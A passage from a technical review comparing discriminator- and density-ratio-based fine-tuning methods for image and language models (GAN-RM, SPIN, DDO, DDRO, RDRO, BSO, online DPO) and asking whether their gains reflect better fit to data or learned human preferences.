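Diffusion-DPO had a similar effect on SD-3.5-M. The tuned model scored higher on all four preference reward models, but DeQA fell by 0.13 and the aesthetic score didn't change. On a second set of prompts, DeQA fell by 0.12. These results come from Chen and colleagues' own Diffusion-DPO training run, and different settings might have avoided the drop in DeQA. A plausible reason for the drop is that Pick-a-Pic dates from 2023, so its winning images often look worse than what SD-3.5-M can already produce. On Stable Diffusion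 1.5, which had more faults to fix, Diffusion-DPO raised DeQA slightly.

Quality can also improve with little effect on preference scores. Stage 2 alone produced 88% of RealAlign's DeQA gain but only 10% of its HPSv3 gain. Stage 1 alone produced 19% of the DeQA gain and 63% of the HPSv3 gain, which raised HPSv3 to 6.83, about the same as Diffusion-DPO. The order of counting matters here too, since Stage 1 supplies 63% of the HPSv3 gain if we count it first and 90% if we count it second.

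Both stages may teach a preference for appealing photographs. Stage 1 imitates photographs selected for their appeal, and Stage 2 contrasts photographs that passed the same filters with copies that contain generated faults. Stage 1's small effect on DeQA could mean that it teaches preference rather than repair, but it could also reflect the weakness of squared-error losses at removing visible faults.

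DeQA is also an imperfect measure of repair, because it estimates quality without comparing images to the model's training data. The Civitai images raised DeQA scores more than photographs did, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's pictures are more like photographs. Chen and colleagues don't report a Fréchet distance or a discriminator's logit, which would measure fit more directly. Their results do show that a preference score can rise without any improvement in image quality, and that quality can improve with only a small rise in preference scores.

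### A reward model trained on 500 chosen images

*Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAN-RM, which also avoids labelled pairs. GAN-RM is closer to DRL than RealAlign is, because it trains a discriminator and uses the discriminator's output as a reward. For the main experiment, its target images were 500 pictures from JourneyDB, a collection made with the commercial image generator Midjourney, rather than photographs.

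Their discriminator is a small network that takes image features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It learns to separate the 500 target images from 500 ordinary outputs of the model they want to tune. They then use the discriminator to score more outputs and add some of those outputs to the discriminator's training data. The highest-scoring outputs count partly as target images, with less weight for lower ranks, and low-scoring ones count as ordinary outputs.

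To tune the image model, Liu and colleagues generate ten images for each prompt. They form a DPO pair from the image with the highest discriminator score, which is the winner, and the one with the lowest, which is the loser. They train the model on 20,000 such pairs, retrain the discriminator on the tuned model's outputs, and repeat the process, for three rounds in total. Unlike DRL, this method uses only the ranking of the images, so it has no unit weight at which the optimum would match the target images exactly.

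| Model | FID to JourneyDB | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.06 | −0.040 | 19.46 |
| with Diffusion-DPO | 68.15 | 0.180 | 19.87 |
| with GAN-RM | 63.61 | 0.240 | 20.03 |
| SDXL | 62.83 | 0.790 | 21.24 |
| with Diffusion-DPO | 63.24 | 1.033 | 21.63 |
| with GAN-RM | 61.95 | 0.893 | 21.31 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GAN-RM beat Diffusion-DPO on all three measures. In a user study with 50 prompts, 14 volunteers chose GAN-RM's images over the untuned model's 74.4% of the time. But on SDXL, Diffusion-DPO raised ImageReward more than twice as much as GAN-RM did, and PickScore more than five times as much. The 500 images therefore substituted well for human labels on the weaker model but poorly on the stronger one.

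The FID column measures closeness to JourneyDB, so a lower value means a model's images are more like Midjourney's. It doesn't show that the images are more like photographs or that the model fits its original training data better.

JourneyDB also reflects people's choices. *JourneyDB* (Sun, Pan et al., 2023) collected its images from Midjourney's public channel on the chat service Discord, where users type a prompt, receive several images and choose their favourite to enlarge. All the collected images are larger than 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which suggests that most are enlarged favourites. If each one was the best of four, selection alone moved the target by log 4, or 1.4 nats, from Midjourney's ordinary output. That output also reflects the taste of Midjourney's developers and of users who often specify lighting, camera angle and artistic style in their prompts.

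Liu and colleagues call the target images "Preference Proxy Data". Their method needs no new labels, but it relies on preferences people had already expressed. It also needs very few images. After one round of training on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 50 target images lowered FID to 66.98, and 500 lowered it only slightly further, to 66.13. Fifty pictures can hardly cover the many ways hands, animals and buildings go wrong, so the discriminator probably learned mostly a general look.

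The same procedure can also teach a model a norm while making its output less like real photographs. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator to separate 15,690 safe images from images generated from unsafe prompts. After tuning, their measure of how often a model produced inappropriate images fell from 42 to 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 51 to 17 for SDXL. They write that the method preserved image quality, but FID to COCO, which measures distance from a collection of ordinary photographs, rose from 110 to 118 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 120 to 126 for SDXL. Images also matched their prompts less closely, as expected when a model leaves out part of what an unsafe prompt describes.

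## Training a model to tell real examples from its own outputs

DRL and GAN-RM both train a separate discriminator to score an image model's outputs. A language model doesn't need one, because it gives the exact probability of any text, and the ratio between two models' probabilities can act as the discriminator. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, January 2024) brought this idea to language models with a method called SPIN (self-play fine-tuning). SPIN starts with a model that has already gone through SFT and gives it prompts from its SFT dataset again. It labels the dataset's response to each prompt as chosen and the model's own response as rejected, whatever their quality.

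### The DPO loss with different labels

Let y be the dataset's response to a prompt, y′ the model's own response and p_k the model at the start of round k. SPIN trains the next model, π, to minimise the average of

−log σ(β log[π(y)/p_k(y)] − β log[π(y′)/p_k(y′)]).

This is the DPO loss, with y as the winner, y′ as the loser and p_k as the base model. SPIN picks the winner by where the response came from, whereas DPO uses a judge. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) describes each round of SPIN as DPO with winners from the SFT data and losers from the previous model.

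Chen and colleagues call the two methods "fundamentally different", partly because SPIN generates new losers every round and partly because DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model of judges. But SPIN's labels fit the Bradley-Terry model too, and they fit it exactly. Suppose we see two responses, a and b, and know only that one came from the data distribution q and the other from p_k. The probability that a is the real one is

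q(a)p_k(b) / [q(a)p_k(b) + q(b)p_k(a)] = σ(log[q(a)/p_k(a)] − log[q(b)/p_k(b)]).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the discriminator's logit, log(q/p_k), as the reward. With that reward, the ideal result of a round is proportional to p_k(q/p_k)^(1/β), as Chen and colleagues also prove. At β = 1, the result is q. They used β = 0.1 for most rounds, so the ideal result exaggerates the differences between the data and the model as much as DRL's default setting does. In the last round they raised β to 5, so the ideal result moves only a fifth of the way from p_k to q on the log scale.

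Training stops once the model matches the data. If p_k equals q, then y and y′ are draws from the same distribution. Swapping them changes the sign of the number inside σ, so each value is as likely as its negative. Because −log σ is convex, its average over a number and its negative is at least log 2, and leaving the model unchanged achieves this minimum. If p_k differs from q, moving the model to q lowers the loss when β is small enough, because the slope of that model's loss with respect to β is −½[KL(q‖p_k) + KL(p_k‖q)] at β = 0.

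The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation, which tries to recover the behaviour in the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits what the model can achieve.

### SPIN against GPT-4's judgements

Chen and colleagues started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B trained with SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues. They sampled 50,000 prompts from the same set. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's generated responses, which doubled the number of pairs. Alami and colleagues, using the smaller Gemma 2B, confirmed that SPIN needs this mixture of old and new generated responses.

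For comparison, Chen and colleagues used a model trained from the same SFT checkpoint with DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4. The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, along with separate results for two of them: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
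|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 58.14 | 43.73 | 26.76 |
| with one more epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 44.39 | 25.85 |
| with DPO | 61.31 | 55.19 | 33.43 |
| with SPIN, one round | 60.80 | 49.18 | 35.10 |
| with SPIN, two rounds | 62.12 | 55.17 | 35.78 |
| with SPIN, four rounds | 63.16 | 54.90 | 38.97 |
| with SPIN, then DPO | 64.05 | 60.07 | 37.98 |

In its second round, SPIN outscored DPO without using any preference labels or new prompts. A preference-style loss can therefore produce the kind of gain people usually credit to preference data. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark that comes closest to testing a norm, SPIN gained 11.2 points and DPO gained 11.5.

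The gains from SPIN and DPO also overlapped. DPO added 3.17 points to the average when applied to the SFT model but only 0.89 after SPIN. SPIN accounts for 85% of the combined gain if we count it first and 46% if we count it second, assuming the order of training doesn't affect the final score.

These scores mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, though, not which responses people like. TruthfulQA and GSM8K accounted for 78% of SPIN's gain, while accuracy fell slightly on two of the other four benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also tested SPIN on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades open-ended answers out of ten, and it raised the score from 5.94 to 6.78 in three rounds.

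### Another model wrote the "human" answers

OpenAI's Turbo models generated the UltraChat dialogues that supply SPIN's chosen responses, although Chen and colleagues describe those responses as human. The Turbo models are the family behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already tuned on human preferences, so SPIN's model could pick up some of those preferences by imitation.

One example in the SPIN paper seems to show this. The prompt is a question about how most commuters travel in Southampton. UltraChat's answer begins with a disclaimer about having no access to current data. The SFT model's answer instead gave figures of 55% for driving, 23% for public transport, 12% for cycling and 10% for walking. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer included a disclaimer about lacking the latest information and described the options without percentages. Admitting ignorance is a norm, which the model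 seems to have learned by fitting its SFT data better.

The model may have learned only the wording of the disclaimer. When asked about economic growth in the town of Horsham after three rounds of SPIN, it again began by saying that it lacked recent data. It then cited a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC and gave a growth forecast of 2.3% a year. A model of this size is unlikely to have memorized such a figure accurately, so it probably made the figure up despite the disclaimer.

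### Later tests of SPIN

SPIN did less well when other researchers tested it. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with SFT on three models, using 50,000 UltraChat examples. After three rounds, SPIN's average score across four benchmarks was within 0.2 points of SFT's on every model. However, the benchmarks didn't include TruthfulQA or GSM8K, where SPIN had originally gained the most.

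Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, went back to the original starting model and compared SPIN with more SFT on ten benchmarks. SPIN raised the average score from 38.56 to 41.14 in three rounds, but the score fell to 40.62 by the fifth. More SFT, on the full 200,000 examples, raised it to 42.01. That SFT also raised GSM8K accuracy from 25.85 to 42.25, whereas Chen and colleagues had found that more SFT on this dataset slightly lowered it. Chen and colleagues' claim that more SFT on this data could not improve the model may therefore depend on the details of training.

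Wang, Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to a vanishing signal. In the extreme case where the model's response is identical to the dataset's, the two halves of the loss cancel and every possible model gets the same loss, log 2. When the distributions match but the two responses are separate draws, the average loss still has a single minimum, at the current model. The signal weakens near that minimum, though, so random variation in the training pairs could move the model away from it.

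Li and colleagues observed that the size of SPIN's gradient began near 10⁴ and quickly fell to about 10⁻⁴, which suggests a different problem. We'd expect a gradient this small if the model had learned to separate its training pairs almost perfectly, which is also when estimates of density ratios are least reliable.

### A better score with a worse fit

SPIN's loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall while both the dataset's response and the model's own become less likely. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the probability of the dataset's responses kept falling during training, and the loss improved only because the probability of the model's own responses fell faster. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that the dataset's responses ended up with higher rewards than the generated ones but lower probabilities.

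This complicates the idea that SPIN repairs the model. A standard measure of how badly a model π fits its data is KL(q‖π), which equals a constant minus the average log-probability π gives to the data. If that average falls, the fit gets worse by this measure, even if benchmark scores rise.

Overshooting the data could have this effect. In the worked example, 98% of the images in the data are sound, compared with 80% of the base model's. With β = 0.1, a model that reached the optimum of one round would produce a broken image about three times in a trillion. Almost every image would look better, but KL(q‖π) would rise from 0.153 to 0.431 nats, because the model would give almost no probability to the broken images that make up 2% of the data.

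SPACE, the method that Wang, Chen and colleagues propose, avoids the problem by classifying each response separately. In its basic form, the loss is

−log σ(log[π(y)/p_k(y)]) − log σ(−log[π(y′)/p_k(y′)]).

Making a real response less likely now always raises the first term. The optimum is q, and a model that has reached q stays there. In the experiments, the dataset's responses became more likely during training. SPACE raised the pretrained Mistral-7B's average over ten benchmarks from 48.42 to 52.43 in five rounds, while SPIN peaked at 49.33.

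T-SPIN, from Wang, Sun and colleagues, adds a preference for the model's latest responses over its initial ones, so that some training signal remains when the latest ones look real. It also removes p_k from the loss, so the reward is just the model's own log-probability. With these changes, the average score rose in every round, reaching 43.47 after the fifth.

Without p_k, however, T-SPIN no longer trains the model toward the data distribution. Its first term compares real responses with generated ones, and fully optimizing that term alone would make π proportional to a power of q/p_k. If the model already matched the data, this ratio would be 1 everywhere, so the optimal π would give every possible response the same probability. Training stops long before that happens, but T-SPIN's higher scores still aren't evidence that the model fits its data better.

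### SPIN with images

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (February 2024), Yuan, Chen and colleagues adapted SPIN to image models. Their method, SPIN-Diffusion, uses denoising errors in place of output probabilities, as Diffusion-DPO does. They used it to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared the result with two Diffusion-DPO models, the released one and one they trained themselves.

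| Model | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.20 | 0.2699 | 0.816 | 5.77 |
| with SFT | 21.45 | 0.2749 | 1.105 | 5.95 |
| with Diffusion-DPO, released | 21.59 | 0.2724 | 0.963 | 5.86 |
| with Diffusion-DPO, their own run | 21.89 | 0.2753 | 1.050 | 5.89 |
| with SPIN-Diffusion, one round | 21.67 | 0.2728 | 1.013 | 6.12 |
| with SPIN-Diffusion, two rounds | 21.96 | 0.2751 | 1.109 | 6.24 |
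| with SPIN-Diffusion, three rounds | 22.00 | 0.2759 | 1.124 | 6.25 |

Yuan and colleagues report that SPIN-Diffusion beats Diffusion-DPO on all four measures by its second round. This is true against the released Diffusion-DPO model, but their own Diffusion-DPO run stayed very slightly ahead on HPSv2 until the third round. All scores are for the best of five images per prompt, which they chose using the same four measures.

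The "real" images in SPIN-Diffusion were the winning images from Pick-a-Pic, not photographs. Diffusion-DPO uses the same dataset. SPIN-Diffusion ignores the losing images, but someone preferred each winner to another image, so the target already encodes human preferences.

The winners also came from other models, namely Dreamlike (a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5) and a test version of SDXL. This probably explains much of the gain in the aesthetic score, where SPIN-Diffusion had its clearest lead. In a sample of Pick-a-Pic pairs, the winner had the higher aesthetic score only 52% of the time, so the 0.48 rise is more likely to reflect the general look of the newer models' pictures than people's choices between them. Training on Pick-a-Pic's losers, or on a random image from each pair, would show how much of the gain depends on those choices.

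### Direct Discriminative Optimization

For a case where the real examples are the model's original training data, we can return to Zheng and colleagues, whose Direct Discriminative Optimization (DDO) appeared in March 2025. SPACE's loss has the same form as theirs, but they applied it to image models. Zheng and colleagues define the discriminator as

D(x) = σ(log[π(x)/p(x)]),

where p is a frozen copy of the base model and π is the copy in training. This matches the ideal discriminator, whose logit is log[q(x)/p(x)], only if π equals q, so training π to be a good discriminator also turns it into a better generator.

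An image's log-probability can run into the thousands, which would push σ to 0 or 1 and leave almost no gradient. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by a β that is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.02, the ideal result would be proportional to p(q/p)⁵⁰, which would be an enormous overshoot. Training stops far short of this because each round takes less than 1% as many iterations as the original training. The best model from one round becomes the frozen copy for the next.

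The table gives FID on standard collections of photographs. EDM and EDM2 are diffusion models. VAR generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text.

| Model and photographs | Before DDO | After DDO |
|---|---|---|
| EDM, CIFAR-10 by class | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| EDM2-S, ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| EDM2-L, ImageNet at 512 × 512 | 1.96 | 1.26 |
| VAR-d30, ImageNet at 256 × 256 | 4.74 | 1.79 |
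| VAR-d30, same photographs, with guidance | 1.92 | 1.73 |

The models had already trained on these photographs, so the gains come from fitting the same data better. Training EDM longer with its original loss didn't improve its FID. The method lowered VAR's FID by 2.95 without guidance but only by 0.19 with it because, as with DRL, guidance had already removed most of the misfit that the method can correct.

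Zheng and colleagues blame the original loss, which in effect minimises KL(q‖p). This divergence rises sharply when the model can't produce some real images, but only slightly when it also produces bad ones. KL(q‖p) is only 0.105 nats if 10% of a model's output is garbage and the rest matches the data perfectly, but it is infinite if the model gives no probability to 10% of the data. A network with limited capacity therefore gets a lower loss by spreading its probability too widely. DDO's second term corrects this because the garbage appears among the model's own samples, where the loss makes it less likely.

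DDO improved the fit without any pretrained features in its loss, so the features that DRL relied on can't be essential to every method of this kind. One difference is that DDO's discriminator starts from a trained image model, so it doesn't have to learn what images look like from scratch. Zheng and colleagues measured fit, not preference, so their results don't show how much judges would like the improvement.

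### What "real" means in each experiment

These methods have similar losses, but the source of the "real" examples determines whether a gain is repair.

| Method | "Real" examples | Where the examples came from | What a closer match means |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO | The base model's training photographs | Cameras | Repair |
| SPIN | UltraChat responses | OpenAI's preference-tuned models | Closer imitation of chosen demonstrations |
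| SPIN-Diffusion | Pick-a-Pic winners | Other image models, then human choice | Movement towards preferred outputs |

Only DDO's gain is strictly repair, because DDO moves the model towards its original training data. SPIN is a borderline case. Its starting model had trained on UltraChat, so matching that data more closely would repair the SFT stage, but it could also teach the model norms in the demonstrations.

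The same loss and data can have different effects on different models. Wang, Chen and colleagues also applied SPACE to the pretrained Mistral-7B, which had not gone through SFT on UltraChat, so the UltraChat responses were a new target for it and moving towards them wasn't repair.

All of these language experiments used UltraChat, and none used pretraining text as the real examples. An experiment that did would be the closest equivalent to DDO, and could show whether a language model becomes more coherent when it learns to tell web text from its own continuations.

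## Methods that treat approved answers as the target distribution

DDO trains an image model to separate real photographs from its own images. If we replace the photographs with answers that an annotator approved of, the same loss becomes a method of preference fine-tuning. We therefore can't determine from the mathematics of density ratios which part of a gain is better fit and which part is values, because that depends on which samples are in the numerator.

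Suppose an annotator reads answers from the base model p and approves a share α of them. Let p⁺ be the distribution of approved answers and p⁻ the distribution of rejected ones. By Bayes' rule,

p⁺(y)/p(y) = P(approved | y)/α.

The density ratio p⁺/p is the annotator's approval rate for the answer y, divided by the average approval rate. It is the same whether the annotator liked y for its honesty or for its lack of broken sentences. We can still split log(p⁺/p) into log(q/p) and log(p⁺/q), as with any other target, but we need a separate data distribution q, which a set of approved and rejected answers doesn't contain.

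### RLHF as imitation

Ordinary RLHF can also be written as imitation of approved answers. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, start with a model of the form p(y) exp(r(y))/Z and fit it to the chosen answers by maximum likelihood, as in SFT. The loss for a chosen answer w is

−r(w) + log Σ p(y) exp(r(y)),

where the sum runs over every possible answer. Nobody can compute that sum, so they let the chosen answer w and the rejected answer l stand in for all the others, with equal weight. Up to a constant, the loss is then −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), the usual loss for training a preference reward model. In their account, reinforcement learning then copies the fitted distribution into a model that can generate text directly.

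Two answers are a crude substitute for all possible ones, and which answers are used changes the target. Xiao and colleagues' own method, DIL, uses rejected answers in place of samples from the base model, so it estimates p⁺/p⁻ instead of p⁺/p. If an annotator approves half of all answers but 90% of one type, p⁺/p is 1.8 for that type and p⁺/p⁻ is 9. Training on the second ratio makes the model favor that type more than the approved answers do, much as SPIN overshoots its dataset when β is small.

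If RLHF imitates the chosen answers, SFT on those answers should ideally give the same result. In practice the results differ, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises KL(p⁺‖π), which does little to discourage bad outputs. Zheng and colleagues blamed the same weakness for misfit in image models. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖p⁺), which penalises answers that are rare among the approved ones. Some of preference fine-tuning's advantage over SFT could therefore come from a closer fit to the same approved answers.

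### Direct Density Ratio Optimization

Most preference methods assume something about how judges compare answers, usually the Bradley-Terry model. Higuchi and Suzuki designed Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO) to avoid this. It needs only a set of approved answers and a set of rejected ones, which don't have to come in pairs. Its main assumption is that the base model is a mixture of the two distributions,

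p = αp⁺ + (1 − α)p⁻,

with the same α for every prompt. Dividing by p⁺ and rearranging gives

p⁻/p⁺ = (p/p⁺ − α)/(1 − α).

The base model's probabilities are known, so replacing p⁺ on the right with π, the model being trained, gives an estimate g of the ratio p⁻/p⁺. DDRO then minimises the average of log(1 + g) over approved answers plus the average of log(1 + 1/g) over rejected ones. This sum is the logistic loss of a classifier that separates approved from rejected answers, and it is lowest when π equals p⁺.

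When α is one half, the loss is, apart from constants,

−log[π(y)/p(y)] for an approved answer y, and

−log[(2p(y′) − π(y′))/p(y′)] for a rejected answer y′.

The first term is ordinary SFT on approved answers. In the second term, 2p − π is what remains of the base model after removing the approved part, and training fits this remainder to the rejected answers. Much of this preference method is therefore maximum-likelihood imitation.

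Higuchi and Suzuki prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, their original loss leads to p⁺. This holds even if judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent. In experiments on four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, DDRO did about as well as DPO or slightly better on five benchmarks, although it didn't use data on which answers were paired.

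The mixture assumption doesn't hold in these experiments because the answers came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses by other language models. An approved answer may differ from the base model's output partly because a more capable model wrote it. In that case, p⁺/p reflects the difference in capability as well as the annotator's approval.

### A ratio with an upper limit

DDRO's ratio, p⁻/p⁺, is infinite for any answer that appears only among rejected answers. Training is also unstable. In the example with α = 1/2, the loss goes to infinity as π's probability for a rejected answer approaches twice the base model's. Higuchi and Suzuki saw sudden spikes in the gradient and added a function that damps them.

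Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out that the proof doesn't cover the damped loss. Their method, RDRO, estimates p⁺/p instead. This ratio can't exceed 1/α, because the approved answers are themselves part of p. The loss is

−E_p⁺[log σ(log(π/p))] − E_p[log σ(−log(π/p))].

This is DDO's loss with approved answers in place of photographs. DDO computes the second average from the base model's own samples, while RDRO computes it from a mixture of approved and rejected answers in the proportions α and 1 − α.

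Takahashi and colleagues tested RDRO with AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and the score is adjusted for answer length. When trained on helpfulness labels from UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B won 17.3% of comparisons after RDRO, 15.7% after DDRO and 9.3% after KTO, another method for unpaired labels. On a second dataset, RDRO and DDRO scored about the same, 17.1% and 17.3%.

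Takahashi and colleagues set α to the share of approved answers in each dataset. For the second dataset this was exactly one half, because its creators had split preference pairs into single answers. That figure doesn't measure how often an annotator would approve of the base model's own answers. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the approval rate can also vary from prompt to prompt. Scores changed little when they tried other values of α, so RDRO seems to be useful even when its assumption is wrong. But a good score under a false assumption doesn't show that the model has reached p⁺.

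### What "true human preference" means

Takahashi and colleagues use "true human preference" for p⁺, the distribution that an annotator defined, and say they don't mean a preference shared by all humans. In their first dataset, the annotator was GPT-3.5 Turbo. A proof that training converges to the "true human preference" therefore shows only that the model will reproduce the kind of answers the annotator approved, even when the annotator is another AI system.

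Approval can also be indirect. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) describes a version of DPO that replaces labelled comparisons with the density of responses a community has accepted, using it to decide which of two answers counts as preferred. The test is whether the tuned model gives a higher average log-probability per token to the answers that people preferred in a separate set of comparisons. Accepted responses could reflect a community's vocabulary, usual topics and post length as well as its norms.

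### DPO as one ratio estimator among many

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, apply ratio estimation to pairs of answers. For a winner w and a loser l, they write the preferred target as

t(w)/t(l) = [p(w)/p(l)] × [P(w beats l)/P(l beats w)]^(1/β).

Training a model on preferences then means matching its ratios to the odds that judges prefer one answer to the other. Kim and colleagues measure the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, which is the gap at one point between a convex function and its tangent line drawn at another point. They call the resulting family of losses Bregman Preference Optimization. One choice of convex function gives logistic regression, which makes the loss exactly DPO. Other choices have the same ideal result but weight the training pairs differently.

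These weights can affect the outcome substantially. Kim and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the dataset's preferred ones. The model's answers won 48.5% of the time when it was trained with DPO and 57.0% with the best of their new losses. With three other losses from the same family, they won between 48.5% and 51.0% of the time. The best new loss also produced more varied answers than DPO, with an entropy of 3.01 compared with 2.80.

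The extra 8.5 points came without any change to the starting model, the labels or the theoretical target. The model may have learned more of the annotators' norms, but the annotators had expressed no new ones. Researchers who compared only the two win rates might credit the improvement to better preference data, when it came from a better estimator.

### Ratio matching for safety

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, give safety a separate term in the ratio. Each answer has a label s, which is 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and an unsafe answer loses C points of reward. The target becomes

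t(w)/t(l) = [p(w)/p(l)] × [P(w beats l)/P(l beats w)]^(1/β) × exp[−C(s_w − s_l)/β],

where "beats" now refers only to helpfulness. The three factors represent the base model, helpfulness and safety. With the logistic loss, this gives an existing method called SafeDPO, whose safety term had previously been a heuristic. BSO usually uses one of Kim and colleagues' other losses, which gives extra weight to pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser.

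A very large C makes training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues first change the data. If the more helpful answer in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the winner and loser. If both are unsafe, they drop the pair. A moderate C is then enough to favour safe answers.

They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, both already instruction-tuned, on about 27,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and tested them on about 3,000 more. Two automated scorers, one for helpfulness and one for harm, rated the answers. On both models, BSO gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than SFT, SafeDPO and two other safety methods. For the Llama model, BSO also came first on both measures when DeepSeek-V4 judged the answers.

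On the Qwen model, a weak safety penalty (small C) left helpfulness high but barely reduced harm. The best balance was at C = 30. From C = 40 upwards, the model became more cautious without becoming safer.

### If safe answers are also more fluent

A separate safety label makes BSO better evidence about norms than an overall preference would, but the model may still have learned about more than safety. Suppose that 90% of the safe answers in the data are fluent, compared with 60% of the unsafe ones. The density ratio of safe to unsafe answers then includes a factor of 1.5 (0.9/0.6) for a fluent answer and 0.25 (0.1/0.4) for a clumsy one. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, someone who ignored safety and picked the more fluent one, guessing when they tied, would choose the safe answer 65% of the time.

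In theory, BSO's safety factor avoids this problem because it depends only on the label. Fluency would enter through the helpfulness factor if annotators find fluent answers more helpful. In practice, the model has to learn what "unsafe" means from a limited number of pairs. Nguyen and colleagues show that the safety term changes the weight of a pair's update but never its direction. Each update makes the whole winning text more likely relative to the whole losing text, so it also reinforces any difference in fluency between them. Pairs with a clumsy safe answer and a fluent unsafe one would help the model separate safety from fluency, but they are only 6% of the pairs in this example.

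Matched pairs would remove the confound. For each prompt, a researcher would need a safe and an unsafe answer that were equally fluent and similar in length and layout, so that fluency added 0 to the log ratio. To find such pairs, the researcher could train a discriminator to distinguish ordinary good writing, q, from the base model's output, p, and keep only pairs whose two answers have the same logit. The log(q/p) part of the reward would then cancel within each pair, leaving only the preference component.

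The researcher could then train one model on matched pairs and another on the same number of unmatched pairs. If both became equally safe, fluency probably would not explain the gain. Exact matching would be difficult because a refusal has little in common with step-by-step instructions. The opposite confound is also possible. Nguyen and colleagues note that the most helpful answer to a dangerous prompt is often the most unsafe, so a model might learn to be vague rather than safe.

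### Why online training helps

Unlike DPO, standard RLHF uses online training, in which a reward model scores new answers from the language model. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why online training usually works better if the aim is only to make the observed preferences likely. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it, and people don't judge the new answers.

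They prove that the two routes give the same result if optimisation is exact and the reward model and language model can express the same set of rewards. They also prove that a version of SPIN with a linear loss makes the same average update as SFT. The term for the model's own samples averages to zero because the model's probabilities add up to 1. Any advantage of the real SPIN over SFT must therefore come from something else, such as its logistic loss or its use of samples from an earlier version of the model.

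In practice, online training still did better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same human comparisons throughout. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries of each post and used the reward model to choose the best and worst as a new pair. The figures in the table, from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, give the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

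| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the online training data with extra prompts barely changed the result, so the gain doesn't seem to come from more samples making optimisation easier. Online training also improved the DPO model when all the original comparisons came from a single SFT model, so the gain didn't depend on varied data. They also doubt that learning to recover from mistakes explains the gain, since a language model can't normally delete a word it has written, which weakens the parallel with drift in image models.

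They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a neural network can learn a good reward model from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn good writing directly. Online training then has to consider only the language models that are optimal for some simple reward, instead of all possible ones. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model of the language model's size.

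If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The later version of the paper tests this in two ways. With two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The other test scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written summary that the model never saw, so judging well would require knowing what that summary said. Online training changed this score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of ordinary DPO raised it to 0.358. Both results fit the explanation, though they come from one small model and can't rule out every alternative.

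These experiments make it hard to treat an online gain as evidence of new values. Online training raised the DPO-tuned 1.4B model's win rate by 9.6 points without any new human judgements. The training may have brought the model closer to norms already in the labels, but a clearer or more complete summary could win for the same reason. According to Swamy and colleagues, online training should help most with qualities that are easy to check and hard to produce. Covering the main point of a Reddit post may be one of them. Honesty is a less obvious case, because checking whether an answer is true may take as much knowledge as writing it.

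## Annotators' preference for text the model already finds likely

In the image experiments, preference scores often rose along with the fit to photographs. In language models, preference training can make the fit to human text worse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked a chat model five times for a joke about cars and got the same one each time, about a car that ran over a fork in the road. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. A model that always produces the same joke fits human text badly, even if the joke is as good as a human one, because people would come up with many different jokes.

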